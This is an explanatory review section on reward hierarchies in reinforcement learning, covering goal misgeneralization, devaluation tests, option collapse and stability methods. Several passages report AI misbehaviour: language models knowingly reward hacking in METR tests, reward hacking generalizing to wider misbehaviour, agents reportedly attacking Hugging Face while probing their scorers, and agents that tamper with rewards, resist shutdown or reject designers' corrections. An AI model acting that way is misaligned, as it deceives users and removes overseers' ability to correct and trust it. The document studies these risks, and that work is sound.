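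In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) returned to keys and chests, using 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in test levels. They mixed test-like levels into training at rates from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With standard training, the agent still collected too many keys unless about 10 per cent of its training levels had more keys than chests. In a different maze, where a mouse had to learn to seek cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, it was enough for 1 per cent of training levels to be test-like.

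Their first theorem shows why rare exceptions may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels have surplus keys. An agent whose goal is to collect keys for their own sake does as well as possible on the other levels and loses at most 1 on these, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can produce the key collector. For example, if 1 per cent of levels have surplus keys, an agent within 0.02 of the best score could still have the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

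They propose training on the levels where the agent does worst relative to what it could achieve. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

the gap between the best possible return on that level and the agent's own. (Here $\theta$ stands for a level, not for the policy's parameters.) An adversary picks levels with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. A key collector has high regret where keys are plentiful, so the adversary will keep choosing those levels. If the agent can tell which level it is on, some policy has no regret anywhere. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest worst-case regret therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets after training.

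In practice, the adversary has to estimate regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best possible return exactly, their most flexible method prevented misgeneralization even when only one training level in 100,000 had surplus keys. When they instead used the best return the agent had ever achieved on a level, the same method did worse than standard training on the keys-and-chests task. An agent that collects too many keys rarely does well where chests are scarce, so its best return on those levels underestimated the best possible return.

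The method also needs a way to produce the unusual levels and a correct reward in them. For a reward hierarchy, these levels must separate every layer from the one beneath it. If the agent fetches lamps to find keys and keys to get food, training needs levels with too many lamps as well as levels with too many keys. A designer who set up the layers by hand at least knows which levels to build, but one who let an outer process learn the layers, as Moyo hopes to, may not.

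### Making the food worthless

Testing an agent with plentiful keys shows whether it takes more than it needs, but not whether its interest in keys still depends on food. Psychologists test for this kind of dependence more directly in animals, using a method called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat can't discover anything new about the lever during the test. If the rat presses less than rats whose food kept its value, its pressing depended on what the food was worth, but if it presses just as much, the pressing has become a habit.

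The same test would work on the key-and-store agent. If each run ends with a meal, and $M = 20$, $\epsilon = 1/15$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the trained agent's estimates are 20 for the open store, $-1 + 0.99 \times 20 = 18.8$ for holding a key and about 16.3 for searching. The experimenter then makes the food worth 0 and repeatedly places the agent directly in the open store until its estimate for the store is close to 0. Finally, the experimenter switches learning off and returns the agent to the start.

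A Q-learning agent will keep searching for keys. It visited neither the key nor the search while the food was worthless, so its estimates for them are still 18.8 and 16.3. It would have to go through the whole sequence again, with learning switched on, before they fell. An agent that plans with an accurate model will calculate $-1 + 0.99 \times 0 = -1$ for getting a key and stay where it is. Both agents learned to value keys because of food, but only the planner's valuation changes as soon as food loses its value.

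Neural networks complicate this test because all their estimates share the same parameters. Lowering the value of the store might lower the value of the key merely because the two look alike. A second key would control for this. Suppose brass keys open a food store and silver keys open a water store of equal worth. If the agent switches to silver keys after the food loses its value, its interest in brass keys depended on food. If it loses interest in both keys, the evidence for that dependence is much weaker.

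If the agent's parameters are fixed, it can't learn about the change from reward, so it can respond only if the change shows up in what it observes. An agent with Keramati and Gutkin's kind of reward could observe its own hunger, and the experimenter could feed it until it was full. But if it was often full near keys during training, it may have learned directly to ignore keys when full, so the experimenter would have to keep that combination out of training.

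Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this devaluation test. Both teams changed only the numbers of keys and chests, so a chest was worth as much as before. Their agents may have wanted keys for their own sake, or kept following a routine that once served to open chests. Devaluation wouldn't distinguish these possibilities either, because both kinds of agent would keep fetching keys. A new maze in which the old routine didn't lead to keys might distinguish them, because only an agent that wanted keys would look for another way to get them.

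### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers can look for evidence inside the network as well as in the agent's behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Pushing a box the wrong way can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent had trained for 250 million steps without an explicit model of the game.

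They trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activations at a given square. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and the other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Across the whole board, their predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

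As it computed, the network also extended some routes forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, and it sometimes replaced a blocked short route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its internal plan became more accurate.

To find out whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues altered them. If $g_{x,y}$ is the network's activation at a square and $w_k$ is the direction that a probe associates with prediction $k$, they set

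$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the direction for "never" to the network's activations at squares on the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route at one other square. The agent then solved the level by the longer walk in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed, and by the longer push in 56 to 81 per cent. Directions from untrained probes produced the longer walk in 28 to 34 per cent of cases and the longer push in 4 to 32 per cent.

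This is strong evidence that training without an explicit model can produce sub-objectives inside a network. "Push this box left from here" is a step towards filling a target, and changing the network's representation of that step changes what the agent does. The result also weakens the link between Turner's restriction and planning, because an agent without a built-in planner can learn to plan. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. Most of their work concerns one architecture, which repeats its computation several times per step and whose layout matches the board.

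These results don't establish what the agent ultimately values, because it still put every box on a target in the altered levels. The researchers had changed its route but not the result. The network might represent filled targets as its goal, or it might only have learned to build routes between boxes and targets. A devaluation test using the same probes could help distinguish these possibilities. The agent would first learn, away from any boxes, that one type of target no longer earned reward. The experimenter could then check whether routes to those targets disappeared from its plan before it moved.

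### Language models that cheat

Language models provide evidence from more realistic training, but it is harder to interpret. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes reward hacking (another name for specification gaming) in its tests in the *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). METR found that the models knew their cheating was not what users wanted and cheated anyway, which a mere misunderstanding of the task can't explain.

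A model that takes the score in an evaluation and leaves the task undone may not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, though it appears to make the choice that defines one. Evaluation scores don't usually train the model, so a model that seeks them may have learned to value something that accompanied reward in training, such as passing an automatic check. To tell whether the model values reward or passing the check, an experimenter would need a case in which one occurred without the other and the model knew it.

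In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking learned in production training generalized to wider misbehaviour. This suggests that training had reinforced something broader than the particular tricks that earned reward, and it is evidence against the hope that a flawed sub-reward harms behaviour only where it applies. But the result doesn't show what goal, if any, caused the misbehaviour. A model with reward as its goal might misbehave this way, and so might one that had become more likely to break rules in general.

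In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that the agents seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how they were scored. Knowing how a scorer works is normally a means to some other goal, and it would help an agent that wanted a high score as well as one that wanted to complete the task. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate which motives lie behind such incidents and how training produced them.

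In such an investigation, researchers could adapt devaluation by convincingly telling the agents that nobody would record or use the score, then checking whether they still tried to find out how the scorer worked. If they did, that interest would no longer depend on the score. If they stopped, their interest might have depended on the score, or they might have taken the announcement as a hint to leave the scorer alone.

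## Whether the hierarchy stays stable as the agent learns

An agent that now fetches keys to get food may later fetch them for another reason, or stop fetching them. A change in the environment, such as a new lock, can disrupt the hierarchy of goals. Learning can also disrupt it, because each layer depends on other layers that are changing too.

### Layers that learn at the same time

Suppose a manager can tell its worker to fetch a key, which leads to a meal worth 20, or to gather berries, which always brings 12. (This ignores discounting and any penalty for holding a key.) At first the worker finds a key within its time limit once in ten attempts, so the key command is worth 2. With practice it succeeds nine times in ten, which raises the command's value to 18. A manager that averages over its whole history, split equally between the two periods, values the key command at 10 and keeps ordering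 berries.

Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. The manager could discard its old experience, but it would then need far more new experience, and the most data-efficient algorithms reuse old data many times. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces HIRO, a two-level system designed to keep that advantage by correcting old experience instead of discarding it.

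In HIRO, the higher level issues a goal $g_t$ every $c$ steps. The goal is a desired change in what the agent observes, such as a new position for its body and limbs. The lower level receives a sub-reward equal to minus its distance from that target:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert.$$

Before the higher level learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the goal in it with one that would make the present lower level act as the old one did. It tries ten candidates $\tilde g$ and picks the one that minimizes

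$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\big\lVert a_i - \mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the action in the record and $\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ is what the present lower level would do. The candidates are the original goal, the change that actually happened, and eight random goals close to that change. If the manager once asked for three metres north and a clumsy worker went one metre east, the new record might show a request for one metre east. The base reward in the record stays the same, and the manager learns what would follow if it gave that command now.

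Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. In one task, a movable block stood between the robot and its target. If the robot walked straight ahead, it jammed the block in its path, so it had to go round and push the block aside. HIRO's best policies after ten million steps succeeded 92 per cent of the time on average, and no other method tested averaged more than 56 per cent. Training without the correction worked quite well on easier tasks, but the correction helped significantly on this task and another hard one.

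Training the lower level first and then freezing it worked better than the correction on a simple gathering task. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the robot needed new skills as it reached new places.

In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) train each level as if the levels below it were already perfect. If a level sets state A as the goal for the level below, which ends up in state B instead, their method, HAC, records B as the goal that was set, which they call a hindsight action. The recorded goal matches the result, as it would if the lower level were perfect, so the record doesn't go out of date as the lower level improves.

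On its own, this would teach a level only about subgoals the lower level can reach, so it might overestimate the value of distant ones. HAC therefore tests some subgoals. During a test, the lower levels follow their current policies without random exploration, and if they miss the subgoal within $H$ steps, the level above receives a penalty of $-H$.

Agents with three levels beat agents with two in every task, and agents with two beat those with a single policy. The two-level version also beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. Levy and colleagues say theirs was the first method to learn three levels at once in tasks with continuous states and actions.

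The methods differ over which version of the worker the manager should plan for. HIRO plans for the current worker, but Levy and colleagues, who developed HAC, argue that HIRO's manager may learn little until the worker's behavior stabilizes. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) objects that HAC's corrected subgoals suit the worker that generated the recorded experience rather than the current one. A worker that once reached a state by chance may be unable to reach it when the manager sets it as a subgoal, although HAC's subgoal tests will catch some of these cases.

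HAC's method of staying stable also makes its upper levels less faithful to the base reward. To keep their records independent of the route the lower levels take, HAC gives the upper levels a reward of $-1$ for each subgoal until they reach the final goal, whatever happens on the way. The upper levels therefore receive no extra penalty for a route that goes through a penalty field instead of around it. This did no harm in tasks where the agent only had to reach a goal, but it would matter wherever the base reward depends on the route.

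Both methods keep the formula for the sub-reward fixed. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a hierarchical agent may also be learning the rewards for its options and the rules for when each option starts and stops, all at the same time. If an option fails in some state, a learned starting rule can make the agent less likely to try it there, so the option never gets the practice it needs to succeed. To address this, Bagaria and colleagues proposed in 2023 a bonus for trying options where they are most likely to improve.

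Learning the parts one at a time avoids much of this instability, but it has the drawback seen with HIRO's frozen lower level. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that researchers still understand the problem poorly, in theory and in experiments. They call for better ways to measure these instabilities and for algorithms that stay stable despite them.

### Options that collapse

A layer can also disappear. When an agent learns options from the base reward alone, as in option-critic, the options often shrink until each lasts a single step. Sometimes one option takes over and runs for the whole episode. Neither change has to reduce the base reward, because an agent can produce the same behavior by choosing every action separately or by following one sufficiently flexible option. The agent may still earn plenty of base reward, so its return may not show that the hierarchy is gone.

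The learning rule makes the shrinkage likely. In each state, option-critic compares the value of continuing the current option $o$ with the value of choosing again:

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s).$$

If $A$ is positive, the option becomes less likely to stop there. But if the agent always switches to the best option when one stops, $V(s)$ is the highest $Q(s,o)$ available and $A$ is never positive. Continuing the best option then has no advantage over choosing again, and every other option should stop. With noisy estimates, each option sometimes looks worse than another and learns to stop a little more often.

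In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) add a penalty $\eta$ for switching. The rule then uses $A(s,o) + \eta$, so the agent keeps its current option unless choosing again is better by more than $\eta$. They argue that a real agent has limited time to think, and that good options let it decide less often. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, the penalty averages $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$ per step. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.02 for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.001 for one that lasts 25 steps on average.

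In their experiments on Atari games, options trained without this cost soon stopped at every step. With it, an agent playing *Amidar*, a game on a grid of paths, kept to one option along a path and switched mostly at intersections. Scores improved too:

| Game | No switching cost | Switching cost of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 5,400 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 |

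These figures come from a version that counts only the immediate penalty for a switch. In a version that also counted future switching penalties, the score on *Hero* ranged from 0 to 19,745 depending on $\eta$. Harb and colleagues note that the penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the values in the game, so a designer has to tune it. A large penalty also makes the agent slow to abandon an option that has stopped working, such as fetching keys after someone changes the lock.

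An obvious improvement is to let the agent learn the cost. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, show why it can't do so simply by maximizing its return. With the policies held fixed, the return after costs is the base return minus whatever the agent pays for switching, so the best cost is always zero. They train the cost to match a separate target instead, which is how much better the current option is than the best alternative:

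$$C(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\Big\}.$$

The cost is high while the current option is clearly the best and falls to zero when another becomes better. Ammoura and colleagues tested this on Pinball, a task in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. After they moved the goal, their agents succeeded in 52 per cent of the next ten episodes, compared with 18 per cent for agents with a fixed cost. Results varied widely between the ten runs of each method, with standard deviations of 27 and 38 percentage points.

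Longer options aren't always better. In a grid of four rooms, a rival method whose cost depended on an option's duration produced options that lasted 27 steps on average, but its agents took 69 steps to reach the goal. Agents with the new cost took 19 steps, using options that lasted three. Ammoura and colleagues don't claim that these options had distinct purposes, so the result is better evidence for quick adaptation than for a lasting layer of sub-objectives. The learned cost also changes during training, since it depends on value estimates that in turn depend on it, and whether the two stabilize together is an open question.

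### Agents that influence their own sub-rewards

So far the agent has had no way to change its reward except by doing what earns it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can interfere with the process that produces the reward. Suppose a program pays the key-and-store agent a bonus whenever a sensor detects a key. The agent could tamper with this arrangement in several ways:

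- It could rewrite the program so that the bonus is larger. This is often called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.
- It could interfere with the feedback that trains or updates the program (feedback tampering).
- It could fool the sensor with a picture of a key, leaving the program alone.

Other kinds of specification gaming don't change the process that calculates the reward. For example, an agent that holds a key forever because the bonus for holding it is too large isn't tampering with its reward.

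Whether an agent wants to tamper depends on how it judges a plan. Let $R_k$ be the reward function that will be in force at step $k$. An agent at step $t$ could add up the rewards it would later receive, or it could judge the same future by its present reward function:

$$\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t} R_k(s_k) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t} R_t(s_k).$$

A hypothetical switch permanently raises the reward for searching from 0 to 50. After pressing it, the agent would keep searching and never pick up a key again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that future is worth 5,000 under the new rewards. Under the current rewards it is worth 0, while continuing to find keys and eat is worth about 110 (with $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$). The agent therefore presses the switch only if it evaluates that future by the new rewards.

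Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter had drawn this distinction in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They call agents of the first kind hedonistic and divide the rest into realistic and ignorant agents. Both judge by their present rewards, but only a realistic agent foresees that its later self will act on the new ones. An ignorant agent expects to go on eating after pressing the switch, so it has no reason to press or avoid it.

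*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that maximizes the reward it receives would rationally tamper with that reward, and would resist being shut down in order to protect the change. This argument assumes that training has produced an agent whose goal is reward, which Turner considers unlikely.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes gives another reason for doubt, which he calls "Finders Keepers". Learning changes an agent's values only when reward differs from expectation. If the agent has already learned that food predicts reward, the reward is fully expected by the time it discovers the reward signal inside its own machinery, so it has no reason to start valuing the signal itself. Byrnes still expects many agents to develop a weak desire for reward alongside their other desires, as most people do.

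A learned reward hierarchy makes tampering easier because one of its layers already changes sub-rewards as part of its normal operation. If that layer trained on a total that included the sub-rewards, it could inflate them without limit, like Moyo's second network. It would also remove every penalty, for the same reason that a learned switching cost falls to zero. If it trains on the base reward alone, only the base reward is worth tampering with.

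The acting agent may still have a reason to interfere. Suppose the outer loop raises the key bonus whenever the agent collects too few keys. An agent that plans far ahead and values future keys at the future bonus could get more reward by collecting few keys until the bonus rises. This would be feedback tampering between two parts of the same system. An agent that values future keys at today's bonus would gain nothing by holding back.

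Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the use of present goals into a working algorithm. When the agent receives a reward it didn't expect, it simulates some further training with that experience and the same amount without it. It then scores each resulting policy by running it for $n$ steps and calculating

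$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

where $\hat R$ is the agent's present model of the reward and $Q$ its present value estimate. It keeps the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score.

In one test, an agent earned reward for moving diamonds to a goal area and lost reward for moving rocks there, but a switch made rocks appear to give ten times as much reward as diamonds. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. The new agent rejected those experiences because a policy of pushing rocks scored badly under its current model. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the new agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

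Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the agent never accepts an experience that makes the simulated policy worse by more than $2\varepsilon$. But nothing guarantees that $\varepsilon$ is small. The agent also needs initial data without hacking, so that its current goals are worth protecting. In the grid worlds, the researchers got this data by removing the exploit from the environment, which requires knowing what the exploit is.

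### Goals that change over a long life

An agent's goals may change as it learns, even if it never tampers with anything. Byrnes compares the learning rule to a "little demon" that edits a planner's desires without understanding its plans. After an unexpected reward, the rule might increase the appeal of whatever the agent was then considering. Byrnes expects the resulting desires to be inconsistent, so that a plan may seem attractive when the agent thinks about it one way and unattractive when it thinks about it another.

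Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* (2023) describes one way an agent might resolve such conflicts. The agent comes to see its narrower values as cases of a simpler, broader value. People do something similar when they decide that honesty and kindness matter because both promote well-being. This can change their behavior, since they may then lie when lying would promote well-being better.

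The same process could reverse the order of derivation in a reward hierarchy. An agent that seeks lamps, keys and food might come to value them all simply as resources. It might then give up meals to accumulate keys, even though keys originally mattered only because of food. Its goals would be simpler and more consistent, but they would no longer serve the base reward.

Ngo's essay is a conceptual argument and doesn't establish how often this happens. The pull towards simplicity competes with the agent's attachment to its existing values, and an agent could also resolve a conflict by making an exception. An experimenter could look for systematization by repeating a devaluation test during training. If the agent's interest in keys depended on food early on but not later, the order of derivation would have changed.

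In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues directly tested whether language-model agents keep to a goal over time. They gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some degree, and drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it got longer.

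Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the result is little evidence of how far the latest agents drift. The models' parameters also stayed fixed, so the experiment measured how well an agent sticks to an instruction during a long task, not how learning changes what it values. This kind of drift disappears when the agent starts its next task, whereas a change to its parameters would persist.

### Correction and assurance

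A designer could try to prevent all these changes by fixing the sub-objectives permanently, but then the agent could not drop a sub-objective that had stopped being useful. A fixed bonus for keys kept the agent holding a useless key after the lock changed, and it would be just as harmful if the designer realized that food was the wrong base reward. Sub-objectives that can change freely would adapt to the corrected reward, but the designer could then learn little about the agent's future goals by testing its present ones.

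An agent that judges changes by its present goals still has this problem. Hibbard proves in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that such an agent will not choose to modify its own goals, which protects it from wireheading. But the same reasoning gives it a motive to resist its designer. If the designer wants to replace food with water as the base reward, an agent that cares about food will expect fewer meals after the change and count that as a loss. Everitt and colleagues classify preventing such an update as reward tampering too.

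Opryshko and colleagues' algorithm could run into the same difficulty even if the agent has no intention to resist. Suppose the designer decides that food should be worth nothing and sets the reward for food to 0. The agent's model still predicts 20, so it would give a low score to a policy learned from the new reward. The agent would tend to reject this correction just as it rejects a hack, because both seem to conflict with what it currently values.

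People have a mixture of the two. Byrnes wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. He suggests a design that might divide an artificial agent's goals in a similar way. Learned "assessment functions" would predict particular results of a plan, such as how much food it will bring, and a simple formula would combine these predictions into a score. The predictions could change with experience, while the designer could read and change the formula at any time.

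In the key-and-store agent, the value of keys would then still derive from the value of food. The agent would gradually stop valuing keys after a change of lock, as it does under ordinary value learning, but would stop immediately if the designer set the weight on food to zero. Byrnes thinks the brain does something like this when hunger makes the prospect of food more attractive, but he has no specific plan for choosing or training the assessments in an artificial agent.

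The design alone also doesn't make the agent accept changes to the formula, and Byrnes expects an agent that understands the arrangement to resist them by default. He thinks the right reward function might instead make the agent specifically want its designers to be able to correct it, but he suspects the designers would need tools for reading the agent's thoughts to make the rewards precise enough.
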